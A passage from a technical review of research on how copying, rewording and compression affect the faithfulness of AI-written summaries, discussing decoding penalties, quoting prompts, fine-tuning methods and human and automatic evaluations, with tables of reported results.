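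Part of this shortfall may be chance, and part may come from averaging. Because the curve flattens towards the copying end, a model that copies heavily on some articles and rewords freely on others will be less faithful on average than one that copies the same amount overall but evenly across articles. For example, an equal mix of the four versions' summaries would have a coverage of 67.9% and a faithfulness of 81.8%, about 1.7 points below the curve.

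The curve is less reliable at its low-copying end. The versions share an architecture, pretraining and test articles, but they were trained on different kinds of examples. A Gigaword headline summarizes a whole article, while the model is given only the first sentence. A headline that names someone first mentioned in the third paragraph therefore has lower coverage and is likely to land in Q1. XSum's summaries have the same flaw. Ladhak and colleagues chose Gigaword because it has far less of this problem, but sorting by coverage concentrates whatever remains in the lowest quarter. Some of the 17-point difference may therefore come from models learning to invent details, and the control is probably too easy to beat at low levels of copying.

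The Wikihow quarters also differ in length. In Q1 the average paragraph has 51 words and the average summary 7.6, a compression ratio of about 7, while in Q4 the averages are 92 and 5.5, a ratio of about 17. A longer paragraph contains more words for a summary to match, so sorting by coverage also sorts by length. Gigaword is the better test of copying because its ratio is about 3.8 in every quarter.

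### Penalizing copied phrases while the model writes

Dreyer and colleagues left the trained model alone and changed how it chooses its words. A language model writes a summary one step at a time, giving each possible next word a probability, and the probability of the whole summary is the product of these. In beam search, the program keeps several partial summaries going at once and finally returns the one with the highest score. Dreyer and colleagues multiplied the score by a factor for each copied fragment f:

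- factor = 2^(−|f|² / h²)

Here |f| is the fragment's length and h is a number that the researcher sets. A fragment of length h halves the score. With h = 4, a single copied word multiplies the score by 0.96 and a run of ten by 0.013. Because the length is squared, a run of ten copied words lowers the score much more than ten copied words scattered through the summary, which would together multiply it by 0.65.

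The program has to apply the penalty before the summary is finished, so it updates the factor at every step. When a new word would extend a copied run from l − 1 words to l, the program multiplies the score by the factor for l and divides it by the factor for l − 1, which is the same as multiplying by 2^(−(2l − 1)/h²). With h = 4, the first copied word multiplies the score by 0.96, the second by 0.88, the third by 0.81 and the fourth by 0.74, for a combined factor of 0.5. Each additional copied word is penalized more than the last, which pushes the model more strongly toward a different word as the run gets longer.

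The factors for a whole summary multiply to 2^(−Σ|f|²/h²). Since Σ|f|² is the copy density times the summary's length, the method in effect penalizes copy density.

In the backup example, the squared fragment lengths of Summary A ("The agent will delete the old backups after checking the copy") add up to 30, so with h = 4 its factor is 0.27. The heavily reworded Summary D has a sum of 2 and a factor of 0.92. The program would choose D unless the model assigned A at least 3.4 times the probability of D, or 128 times with h = 2. Summary C, the instruction to delete the customer table, has a factor of 0.71, so the penalty also favors it over A. The penalty does not depend on meaning, so accuracy depends entirely on the model's probabilities.

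Dividing by the factor instead of multiplying rewards copying, and a smaller h makes either effect stronger.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to BART models for three news collections, CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Multi-News. In Multi-News, professional editors summarize several articles on the same event. The team trained two Multi-News models, one that read up to 800 words of the combined articles and one that read up to 500. Running the four models at different settings produced 17 sets of 600 summaries. Mechanical Turk workers judged one randomly chosen sentence from each summary, so the faithfulness scores below are percentages of sentences.

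| Model | Copying rewarded (h = 2): MINT / faithful | No change: MINT / faithful | Mild penalty (h = 4): MINT / faithful | Strong penalty (h = 2): MINT / faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 9.7 / 94.8 | 17.6 / 91.2 | 43.5 / 87.0 | 70.8 / 76.7 |
| Multi-News, 800 words | 26.8 / 82.2 | 37.0 / 73.5 | 56.1 / 68.5 | 76.2 / 53.5 |
| Multi-News, 500 words | 33.6 / 73.5 | 45.9 / 66.5 | 62.3 / 59.7 | 79.7 / 46.5 |
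| XSum | 74.5 / 51.7 | 80.8 / 45.3 | 84.0 / 43.7 | 88.3 / 40.7 |

The seventeenth setting rewards copying still more strongly (h = 1). Dreyer and colleagues used it only on the XSum model because that model reworded so persistently. The setting lowered MINT to 55.8% and raised faithfulness to 53.7%.

Within every model, faithfulness fell each time MINT rose. The measurements seem stable enough to support this. Dreyer and colleagues sent the same 600 summaries to workers twice, several weeks apart, and got results of 91.2% and 92.0%.

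Between its two extreme settings, the CNN/DailyMail model lost 0.30 points of faithfulness per point of MINT. The loss was 0.58 for the 800-word Multi-News model, 0.59 for the 500-word model and 0.40 for XSum, but these rates cover different ranges of MINT. The rate also varied within the CNN/DailyMail model's range, from only 0.16 between no change and the mild penalty to 0.38 between the mild and strong penalties. With the mild penalty, faithfulness fell by about four points and the summaries copied much less.

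A difference of a few percentage points in the share of error-free sentences can matter a good deal over a whole summary. If errors in different sentences were independent, a three-sentence summary from the CNN/DailyMail model would be error-free about 85% of the time at the setting that copies most (0.948³) and 45% of the time at the setting that rewords most (0.767³).

### The same rewording, different error rates

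Because the penalty moves each model along a range of MINT scores, it also allows a comparison of models at the same level of rewording. Dreyer and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's results and read off the faithfulness at a MINT of 50%. It was 84.4% for CNN/DailyMail, 68.9% and 64.4% for the two Multi-News models, and 56.7% for XSum. (An ordinary least-squares line through the published points gives 83.4% for CNN/DailyMail and 57.5% for XSum, which makes no difference to the argument.)

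The XSum figure is an extrapolation, since that model's MINT score never fell below 55.8%. But at a MINT of 55.8%, the CNN/DailyMail model's faithfulness would be about 82%, judging by its two nearest settings, while the XSum model's was 53.7%. The gap of nearly 30 points is larger than the 18 points the CNN/DailyMail model lost over its whole range. A model's training data and the kind of summary it has to write can affect faithfulness more than how much it rewords.

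The CNN/DailyMail and XSum models also summarize different articles at different lengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. Dreyer and colleagues did remove one source of unfairness by restoring each XSum article's opening sentence, which the model had not seen, before workers judged the summaries. The model could then get credit for correctly guessing a date from outside knowledge. Even so, workers judged fewer than half of the sentences it produced under its normal settings to be faithful.

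The two Multi-News models are a better comparison because they share a collection and differ in how much of each article they take as input. The editors' summaries cover the full articles, so a 500-word input leaves out more of the material the summaries refer to. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the 500-word model learned to hallucinate more. At a MINT of 50%, it was 4.5 points less faithful than the other model. The difference is modest, and the 500-word model also has less text to work from when generating summaries, but the result supports the suspicion that unsupported training summaries cause some of the errors that researchers attribute to rewording.

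Dreyer and colleagues also had workers judge the faithfulness of 4,200 summaries from five existing systems. BART and BOTTOMUP had nearly the same MINT on CNN/DailyMail (16.8% and 17.2%), but 91.2% of BART's sentences were faithful, compared with 67.3% of BOTTOMUP's. For PGC, which copied the most, 92.5% of sentences were faithful, close to the 91% estimated above from Durmus and colleagues' data.

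### Scores that reward rewording

To compare systems that reword to different degrees, Dreyer and colleagues combine the two measures into one:

- adjusted score = (2 × faithfulness + MINT) / 3

A system that rewords more keeps the same score if it loses half a point of faithfulness for each point of MINT it gains, and its score rises if it loses less. The CNN/DailyMail model loses 0.30 points per point of MINT, so its score rises from 66.5 at the setting where it copies most to 74.7 where it rewords most. Over the same range, the share of its sentences that workers judged unfaithful rises from 5% to 23%. The Multi-News models lose more than half a point per point of MINT, so their scores fall.

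Dreyer and colleagues present abstractiveness as a desirable stylistic quality and faithfulness as a basic requirement, and they give faithfulness double weight, following a common convention. That weighting may suit a news digest, but it would be a poor way to choose a system that summarizes plans for approval, where a fourfold increase in unsupported sentences shouldn't count as an improvement.

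Readers sometimes preferred the reworded summaries, though. When workers compared CNN/DailyMail summaries with and without the mild penalty, 46.5% found the penalized version more informative and 36.5% the unpenalized one. For coherence, 39.2% preferred the penalized version and 36.7% the unpenalized one. But the penalized summaries were about four points less faithful. On Multi-News, however, workers found the unpenalized summaries more informative but less coherent, and on XSum about 65% saw no difference.

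### What the penalty can show about cause

This kind of experiment keeps more constant than the other two. The model's parameters and the articles stay the same, so the change in faithfulness must come from the change in how the program picks words.

The experiment, however, measures the effect of forcing a model to reword, which may be worse than the effect of rewording by choice. The penalty for copying applies equally to a clause that has a good paraphrase and to a name, number or technical term that has none. Once the model has copied "the staging", the growing penalty makes it less likely to finish with "server". A capable writer asked to use their own words would keep the name and rephrase the text around it. The rates of loss are therefore probably higher than they would be for a model that could choose what to reword.

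The penalty may also affect length, since each additional copied phrase lowers the score and a shorter summary has fewer of them. Dreyer and colleagues note that they did not aim to control length.

Copied fragments can be part of an error. Dreyer and colleagues illustrate the annotation task with a summary of a story about the game show *The Price Is Right*. The article says Bob Barker returned for the April 1 edition, hosted the first game and handed over to Drew Carey, "who finished up". The summary says Carey finished up "the show's final episode" on April 1. It copies "finished up" from the article but attaches the words to an event the article doesn't report.

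### Telling a model to quote

With a modern language model, the easiest way to change copying is to ask for it. Long and colleagues did this with four models, the largest of which was DeepSeek-V3 in its version of March 2025. The task was to answer questions from supplied passages. The questions came from RAGTruth, from PubMedQA (biomedical research questions) and from a part of FaithEval whose passages deliberately contradict well-known facts. They compared five sets of instructions:

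- Attributed: answer strictly from the passages.
- Citations: do the same, and cite the numbered source sentences behind each statement.
- Reordered: copy out every relevant sentence exactly, then put the copied sentences in the best order.
- Linked: do the same, but write transitions of up to 15 words between the copied sentences.
- Refined: write an answer that copies heavily, then revise it on the advice of a second instance of the model, for up to five rounds.

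The target for the refined answers was a copying score of 0.99, to which coverage contributes up to 0.6 and density up to 0.4. Under this formula, an answer can reach the target only if at least 98% of its words are in copied fragments and its density is about 6 or more.

The table gives each model's average score from two automatic faithfulness checkers, MiniCheck and AlignScore, across the three sets of questions.

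| Model | Attributed | Citations | Reordered | Linked | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 | 60.5 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 77.4 | 91.4 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.5 | 81.6 | 91.7 | 86.8 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 | 74.6 | 91.0 | 80.5 | 88.9 |

Every form of quotation scored higher than the attributed answers for every model. DeepSeek-V3 went from 71.9 to 91.0 when its answers consisted of reordered source sentences. Asking for citations raised the score by 3 to 9 points for three models but lowered it by 17 for Mistral-7B. Refined answers scored within three points of reordered ones for all four models and were more fluent by an automatic measure.

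### How far to trust the checkers

Only automatic checkers scored the answers in this experiment. A reordered answer consists of sentences from the passages (the program accepted a sentence only if it matched the source almost exactly), so a perfect checker should pass nearly all of it. On RAGTruth, DeepSeek-V3's reordered answers scored 92.9 with AlignScore and 75.5 with MiniCheck. The scores differ by 17 points for the same text, and they are not the percentage of claims that the passages support.

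The checkers probably underrate the attributed answers too. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V3's attributed answers scored 56.4 with MiniCheck and 59.6 with AlignScore. According to the human labels that Pham and colleagues analyzed, about 88% of the sentences that models from 2023 or earlier wrote in their own words on RAGTruth were supported. It seems unlikely that a much stronger model from 2025 was supported only 60% of the time. More plausibly, the checkers penalize a good deal of accurate rewording. If they penalize it more than quotation, as the scores that Ladhak and colleagues plotted against copy density suggest they might, part of DeepSeek-V3's 19-point gain comes from the checkers. The experiment can't show how large that part is, but a few hundred human judgements of the attributed and reordered answers would.

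The instructions also changed more than how much the model copied. To produce a reordered answer, the model first searches the passages for relevant sentences, with instructions to include any it is unsure about, and then composes the answer. That extra step could improve faithfulness even if the model reworded the sentences afterwards. It also tends to leave more of the source in the answer than a summary can include. A fairer test would have the model select the same sentences in both conditions and then either quote or paraphrase them.

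Unfaithful answers in FaithEval may have a different cause. When the passage contradicts what the model learned in training, the model may answer from its training instead, and quoting the passage prevents this. An agent summarizing its own plan rarely faces such a contradiction, although it could make a similar mistake by describing what plans like it usually contain. Answering a question also requires only the part of the text that bears on it, while a summary has to cover the whole text.

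The age of the models limits all three experiments. BART dates from 2019, and Long and colleagues tested nothing newer than DeepSeek-V3. The effect went in the same direction in all three, but its size in the strongest models of 2026 can only be extrapolated. It might shrink because a better model could have a flatter control curve, but BART's results don't show how much flatter.

### Errors at the joins

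Long and colleagues also had a language model, Qwen3-32B, compare pairs of answers and pick the one that less often altered key information, such as a number or a date, or linked unrelated parts of the text to reach a conclusion the text doesn't support. They turned the verdicts into chess-style ratings, in which a higher number means more wins.

Averaged over both kinds of error, DeepSeek-V3's linked answers had a rating of 1,390, compared with 1,477 for its attributed answers and 1,573 for its reordered ones. On the usual chess scale, a reordered answer would beat a linked one about three times in four. Linked answers also had the lowest rating for Llama-3.1-8B and the second lowest for Qwen2.5-72B, but they did well for Mistral-7B.

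The linked and reordered answers start from the same instruction to extract sentences and differ mainly in the short transitions between those sentences. For three of the four models, letting the model write the transitions removed much or all of the advantage of quoting, at least as judged by Qwen3-32B. A transition such as "as a result" adds a claim about how two quoted sentences relate that the source may not make. A summary of the backup plan could quote "delete the old backups" and "copy the customer table" exactly, but joining them with "then" would put the deletion first.

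## Methods that aim to be more faithful without copying more

A model may make more errors when it rewords either because rewording is inherently risky or only because that model is bad at it. A method that raised faithfulness without increasing or reducing copying would support the second explanation. It could raise the control curve, making summaries more faithful at every level of copying, or flatten it, so that extra rewording reduced faithfulness less.

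### Two training methods against the control curve

Ladhak and colleagues tested two published remedies by retraining BART with each. Loss truncation, which Kang and Hashimoto introduced in 2020, drops the training examples that the model predicts worst. A reference summary with details that are not in the article is hard to predict, so many of the dropped examples are probably unfaithful. Goyal and Durrett's method (2021) uses a checker, DAE, to compare each grammatical link in a summary, such as the one between a verb and its subject, with the article. Training then ignores the words that DAE marks as unsupported.

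On Gigaword, loss truncation raised faithfulness from ordinary BART's 83.3% to 87.2%, and DAE training raised it to 86.3%. Both methods also copied more. Loss truncation's coverage was 79.55%, which lies between the models trained on the third and fourth quarters of the data (Q3 and Q4). If the control curve runs straight between those two models:

- position between Q3 and Q4 = (79.55 − 73.64) / (86.94 − 73.64) = 0.444
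- faithfulness on the curve = 86.67 + 0.444 × (89.17 − 86.67) = 87.8
- effective faithfulness = 87.2 − 87.8 = −0.6

Ladhak and colleagues plot the curve but give no values for points between the four models, so the last two columns below come from this calculation, not their paper. The selector and the oracle are explained after the table.

| System (Gigaword) | Coverage | Faithful | Curve at that coverage | Effective faithfulness |
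|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |
| Selector, strictest setting | 79.9% | 88.0% | 87.9% | +0.1 |
| Oracle | 63.6% | 98.0% | 81.1% | +16.9 |

Neither training method scored above the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying more, but their numbers don't fully support this. Between ordinary BART's coverage and loss truncation's, the curve rises by only 0.6 points, while loss truncation gained 3.8. Ordinary BART starts well below the curve, and most of the gain came from closing that gap. The Q3 model closed it without any special method, copying slightly less than ordinary BART while being 3.3 points more faithful. This may be because reference summaries with unsupported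 details, which loss truncation and DAE training also screen out, tend to fall in Q1.

With 200 summaries per system, each faithfulness score has a standard error of up to about 2.5 points, so the differences of −0.6 and −1.2 could be due to chance.

Ladhak and colleagues write that, on Wikihow, loss truncation was below the curve and DAE training was above it. This is true only if their table of quartile models prints the two Wikihow columns in the wrong order, as suspected earlier. With the columns swapped, loss truncation is 0.9 points below the curve and DAE training is 0.3 above. As printed, loss truncation would be about 12 points above.

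### Choosing among four candidates

Ladhak and colleagues' own method selects among the outputs of the four quartile models without changing the models. Each model summarizes the article, and the FactCC classifier scores the summaries for faithfulness. The method then picks the summary that copies least among those scoring above a threshold. FactCC had been trained on artificial errors in another dataset and worked poorly here, so the team trained it further on the human judgements they had collected for the curve. They used tenfold cross-validation so that the classifier never scored a summary it had trained on.

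The selector copied much less than ordinary BART (64.6% coverage against 76.1%) and was about as faithful. It scored 2.5 points above the curve on Gigaword and, with the columns swapped, about 1.2 points above it on Wikihow. It sometimes chose freer summaries than the other systems produced. For a paragraph on how to describe the people in a study, it chose "Describe all participants thoroughly and with care", while the DAE-trained model wrote "Identify the people who take part in the study".

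The oracle uses the human judgements to pick the most faithful of the four summaries for each article, preferring the one that copies least. On Gigaword, its choices had 63.6% coverage and 98% faithfulness, about 17 points above the curve. So for nearly every article, at least one of four ordinary models had written a summary that people judged faithful, and many of those summaries were substantially reworded.

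The oracle's result does not show that a program could find the faithful summaries, because the oracle chose them using the annotators' judgements. Ladhak and colleagues appear to have scored it with those same judgements, so summaries that annotators wrongly passed would raise its score. If all four summaries of an article were unfaithful, and annotators wrongly passed each with a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one passed would be 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). The oracle's true faithfulness rate is therefore probably somewhat below 98%. At nearly the same coverage, the trained selector achieved only about a seventh of the oracle's 17-point gain.

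### Checking the summary while the model writes it

A selector can only choose among finished summaries. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, also used a checker earlier, when the program picks each word. Their simpler method, re-ranking, takes the ten candidates from a beam search and returns the one that scores best on a combination of four automatic checks. The second method, lookahead, considers the five most probable next words, has the model complete the summary after each one, and scores the completed summaries:

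- score of a next word = log P(summary so far, given the article) + w × h(completed summary, article)

Here h is the faithfulness check and w is its weight. The check needs a completed summary because scoring the unfinished text barely helped. In Wan and colleagues' example, the more probable next word leads to an invented detail, and lookahead makes the model choose a less probable word that leads to a faithful sentence.

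They applied both methods to BART models for XSum and CNN/DailyMail, and Mechanical Turk workers judged 200 summaries per system from each collection. On XSum, the share of summaries with no factual error was 43.5% with ordinary beam search, 49.5% with re-ranking and 56.5% with lookahead. On CNN/DailyMail, it was 98.0% with ordinary beam search and 98.5% with both methods. Workers found the lookahead summaries the most informative on both collections, so the gain in faithfulness did not come from including less information.

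Wan and colleagues report that lookahead raised faithfulness on XSum by 29.9% and also increased copying, lowering MINT by 7.3%. They present this ratio of about four to one as favorable, but both figures are relative changes. In absolute terms, faithfulness rose 13 points, and MINT fell about 6 points if ordinary beam search scored about 81%, as Dreyer and colleagues' XSum model did.

Wan and colleagues did not build a control curve, but Dreyer and colleagues' experiment, which also used BART on XSum, can serve as a rough one. Dreyer and colleagues raised faithfulness by 6.4 points by rewarding copied phrases, while lookahead raised it about twice as much, with a similar drop in MINT. Even their strongest reward for copying left the model less faithful than lookahead did. The articles, workers and instructions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that about half of lookahead's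 gain came from something other than copying.

BS-Fact, the check that guides lookahead, measures how closely each word of the summary matches some word in the article. In the backup example, "delete the customer table" uses only words from the plan, so BS-Fact would probably score it well. A better check might improve the results, but lookahead has to run the check on five completed summaries for every word it writes. Lookahead took about 3 seconds per summary on the XSum model, compared with 0.39 seconds for the fastest ordinary method. Wan and colleagues cut this to 0.49 seconds by training a second model to imitate the lookahead summaries. The second model kept part of the gain on automatic measures.

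### Training on marked errors

The methods above use scores for whole summaries, even if only three words are wrong. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, trained models on the exact words at fault. Four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarized news articles and chat dialogues, and GPT-4o marked the phrases that the source did not support. This produced about 112,000 labelled summaries. The team then compared three ways of using the marks, each combined with ordinary training on the summaries that had none:

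- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training signal for marked words, so the model learns to make them less probable.
- Unlikelihood training adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each marked word, where p is the probability the model gave it.
- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on the good summaries and another on the bad ones, then adds part of the first change to the original model's parameters and subtracts part of the second.

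With gradient ascent, the model can keep lowering its loss without limit by pushing p towards zero. The unlikelihood penalty shrinks to zero as p does, so it has little effect once the model has stopped using the word. This fits the results, in which gradient ascent helped only at a weight of 0.01 and left models unable to write coherent text at high weights, while unlikelihood training was still effective at a weight of 0.7.

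On the dialogues, the largest model scored 0.900 on AlignScore after ordinary training, 0.918 after gradient ascent or unlikelihood training, and 0.928 after task vector negation. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also preferred all three methods to ordinary training. But GPT-4o had marked the errors in the training data too, so the models may partly have learned to match its judgments. BARTScore fell in most cases, and Huang and colleagues dismissed it as unsuitable. They report no human evaluation and say that the reliability of GPT-4o's marks remains an open question.

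Their main results also don't include a measure of copying. A penalty on unsupported phrases should in principle leave good paraphrases alone, which makes this approach a promising way to improve faithfulness without more copying. But a model could also learn to avoid the penalty by quoting the source. Comparing copy coverage before and after training would show whether this happened.

### Remedies that raise copying

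Two further methods raise copying on purpose. The first, *BLooP*, is roughly the reverse of Dreyer and colleagues' penalty. At each step, it finds the words that follow the last written word anywhere in the source and adds a constant α to the model's raw score for each of them. This multiplies the odds of each such word against any unboosted word by e^α, which is about 20 for Llama-3.1-8B (α = 3) and about 400 for Gemma-2-9B (α = 6). The method needs no training and skips the boost when the model is about to end the summary.

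The boost increased copying as intended, with the share of steps at which the last word also occurred in the source rising by 2 to 12 points for all three models and every set of documents. Annotators also compared Llama's summaries of 50 articles with and without the boost. They judged the boosted summary more faithful for 9 articles and the ordinary one more faithful for 4, and found no difference for 37. *BLooP* calls this a significant improvement, but a split of 9 to 4 or wider would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

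An example in *BLooP* shows how copied pairs of words can still produce an error. In a football article, the club chairman said three men would form a "sporting director by committee". With the boost, Gemma attributed the remark to Aldridge, the departing chief executive. The article contains both "Aldridge said" and "said the trio", so the method boosted each step towards the false attribution. Without the boost, Gemma made a different error, apparently counting Aldridge as one of the three. *BLooP* presents this article as one where the method improved the summaries on every automatic measure.

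The second method is CopyPasteLLM, which Long and colleagues trained on the quoting answers from their experiment with instructions. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. Automatic checks and a language-model judge picked the preferred answers, which quoted heavily. The rejected answers included ordinary reworded ones. The training set had only 365 questions, with about five pairs for each.

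The resulting models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, chose the correct answer 89% to 93% of the time on FaithEval, whose passages contradict well-known facts. They beat the best competing method by 12 to 25 points, but 241 of their 365 training questions also came from FaithEval, and the closest competitor had trained on a different dataset. On ConFiQA, which CopyPasteLLM had not trained on, the Llama-3 version scored about 5 to 9 points higher than the best competitor that had not trained on it either.

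In these accuracy tests, the model chooses an answer, so the tests measure whether it relies on the passage over its own memory. Training could make a model rely more on its source without making it reword less, but the tests don't show whether this model rewords accurately. They also include no summaries or human judges.

### How far the tradeoff can move

Some slope in the control curve is hard to avoid. A sentence copied whole is nearly always faithful, so rewording can at best match it, and any errors the model makes in its own words lower the curve at the reworded end. But this does not determine how steep the slope is. The oracle's choices suggest that models from 2019 could already write faithful rewordings of most Gigaword articles, and on XSum lookahead found more faithful rewordings than the ordinary program did. Error rates also depend heavily on the model. In Huang and colleagues'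 data, GPT-4o marked errors in 83% of the dialogue summaries by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and in 30% of those by one with 8 billion. These improvements suggest that rewording itself is not the limit, unless the better model and the better search helped only by copying more.

None of these methods solves the problem, though. The Gigaword selector generally improved faithfulness for a given amount of copying, but it did not much weaken the link between the two. Across its five strictness settings, coverage rose from 54.8% to 79.9% and faithfulness from 76.8% to 88.0%. At the strictest setting, it was no better than an ordinary model that copied as much. With lookahead, 87 of the 200 XSum summaries still contained an error. The methods that try to preserve rewording also rely on an automatic checker or on GPT-4o's marks to tell good rewordings from bad ones, and the checkers are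 least accurate on heavily reworded text. None of these methods modified a model with more than 12 billion parameters, so how much they would improve a much stronger model is unknown.

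## What compression does to faithfulness

Penalties on copying and instructions to quote change how much of the source's wording a summary keeps. Rewording a text doesn't have to shorten it, but most summarizers do both, so some errors that seem to come from rewording may come from shortening.

Shortening a text can harm a reader by introducing claims the source doesn't support or by leaving out something the reader needed to know. A faithfulness score measures only unsupported claims, so a model can sometimes improve its score just by writing less.

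### How shortening leads to errors

To save words, a summarizer can merge facts from several sentences, drop a condition, or replace particulars with a general statement. Suppose a plan reads: "The agent will copy the customer table to the staging server. It will delete the old backups once an engineer has checked the copy." A summarizer could merge these 24 words into 15: "The agent will delete the old backups once an engineer has checked the customer table." Every word comes from the plan, but in the summary the engineer checks the original table instead of the copy.

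A shorter version, "The agent will copy the customer table and delete the old backups", leaves out the engineer. Conditions are easy to lose because the sentence is still grammatical without them. Some cuts, such as removing "to the staging server" from the first sentence, don't harm faithfulness because they leave a weaker claim that the plan still implies. Removing the condition on the deletion makes the claim stronger.

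The source may or may not support a general statement in a summary. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a summary that turned "more than 200 people" into "a large crowd". The article supports that wording, so the reader loses only the number. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) contains an invented example of an unsupported generalization, written as a guide for producing test texts that cause summarizers to make mistakes. The source reports a 12% rise in the use of digital advisory tools among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter. The summary reports a 12% rise without the region, client group or period, so its claim extends to clients the source does not cover.

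Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models broaden claims. They tested ten models in 2024 and in March 2025, collecting 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one for 65 of these abstracts, and for 80 when it was prompted to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models, that prompt nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how often they contained one.

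This is a strict standard, since even changing "was effective" to "is effective" fails it, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that not every such change misleads. They varied the model, the prompt and the randomness of the output, but not the length. However, they also compared the models' summaries with those that experts write for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which shorten the articles too. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles', while the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Overgeneralizing therefore seems to be a tendency of particular models more than an unavoidable result of shortening.

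### Sentences that merge other sentences

In *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019) studied sentence merging in summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles by five systems, including PGC, BOTTOMUP and FASTRL. They used a program to find the merged sentences. For each summary sentence, the program found the article sentence with the most similar wording, removed the shared words from the summary sentence, and searched again. If a second article sentence shared at least two content words with what remained, the summary sentence counted as merged.

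The sample covered 100 articles and 600 merged sentences, 100 from the human-written summaries and 500 from the systems. Each system contributed in proportion to how often it merged, so one supplied 171 sentences and FASTRL only 16. About four Mechanical Turk workers judged each sentence. They rated 61.7% of the systems' merged sentences as faithful, compared with 88.4% of the human ones. The 61.7% weights every system equally, and weighting by number of sentences lowers it to about 57% because the systems that merged most were faithful less often.

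The way a sentence combined its sources mattered a great deal:

| How the sentence merges two source sentences | Faithful | Highlighted source sentences cover its content |
|---|---|---|
| Joins pieces of similar length | 82.6% | 94.4% |
| Joins a long piece and a short one | 69.4% | 84.6% |
| Swaps a pronoun or description for another one | 53.1% | 77.6% |
| Any other way | 25.2% | 27.0% |

The swap is the error in the merged backup sentence, where "the customer table" replaced "the copy". The last row is less reliable because the program usually highlighted the wrong two article sentences for workers to see. Some workers may have marked a summary sentence unfaithful because they looked for support in the wrong place. Lebanoff and colleagues also report fairly low agreement between workers.

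The study cannot show how much merging sentences adds to the error rate, because workers did not judge sentences that shorten a single source sentence. Lebanoff and colleagues point to earlier work that found errors in 25% to 27% of summaries by similar systems, compared with 38% of their merged sentences. In the annotations by Durmus and colleagues, BOTTOMUP scored lower on merged sentences (57%) than on all its non-verbatim sentences (64%), but PGC scored higher (77% compared with 70%).

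In the human summaries, 32% of sentences combined several source sentences, compared with 24% for the system that merged most and 6% for PGC. *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (2020) took this gap as a reason to train models to merge better. The human summaries also scored much higher on faithfulness, which suggests that a competent writer can merge sentences faithfully. But the systems date from 2017 and 2018, so their results are weak evidence of how often current models make errors when merging.

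### Tests that vary the length

The most direct test is to ask the same model for a short and a long summary of the same text. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, did this with four models and Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The short summaries were to have 100 to 200 words and the long ones up to 30% of the article's length. A program split each summary into single facts and scored each fact against the article with Vectara's detector. Yang and colleagues report the scores for each fifth of the summary. Averaged over all five parts and all article lengths, they come to:

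| Model | Short summaries | Long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Shorter summaries were better supported than longer ones for two models, about equally supported for Qwen, and slightly less supported for Mistral. On government reports, Llama also did slightly better with long summaries (0.84 against 0.82). One of the paper's tables prints GPT-4o mini's figures under Llama's name, so the top two rows may be mixed up, though both show a decline.

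On average, support was weakest in the last fifth of the summary for every model, except in Mistral's long summaries. On 3,000-token articles, the score of GPT-4o mini's long summaries fell from 0.75 in the first fifth to 0.58 in the last. Having Llama summarize an article in chunks and then merge the partial summaries reduced the drop at the end from about 10 points to 2. But the weak endings don't explain the effect of length. Short summaries also got worse towards the end, and GPT-4o mini's long summaries scored 0.05 to 0.07 lower than its short ones in every fifth.

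The scores measure only unsupported content, and they may be too low for facts that merge information. The method compares each fact with one piece of the article at a time and keeps the best match, so a correct fact that follows only from two passages together can score badly. Short summaries probably contain more such facts.

The models also missed the requested lengths. When prompted for a 1,400-to-1,750-word summary of a 7,000-token article, the four models averaged 751 to 925 words. Llama and Mistral overshot the short limit by about 80 words. *BeLLMan* (2025) tested models on summaries of 100 research papers, at requested lengths from 100 to 1,000 words, and found that larger models came closer to the target but still missed it. Studies that vary the requested length should therefore also report the actual length, as Yang and colleagues do.

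Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, limited the number of sentences instead. Their method has a model write twelve summaries, splits them into sentences, and picks at most B of those sentences for the final summary. In its general form, it looks for the set of sentences with the highest value of:

- Σ uᵢ − α Σ Rᵢⱼ

Here uᵢ combines how much of the source sentence i covers with how well the source supports it, Rᵢⱼ is the overlap between two chosen sentences, and α sets the penalty for repetition. The version in the table uses a different formula for variety but the same scores. Wang and colleagues compared it with ordinary output at limits of two to five sentences. These are the results for PRIMERA, a model trained on Multi-News:

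| Sentences allowed | Ordinary: support score | Ordinary: every sentence supported | Selected: support score | Selected: every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5 | 81.0% | 92.9 | 96.0% |
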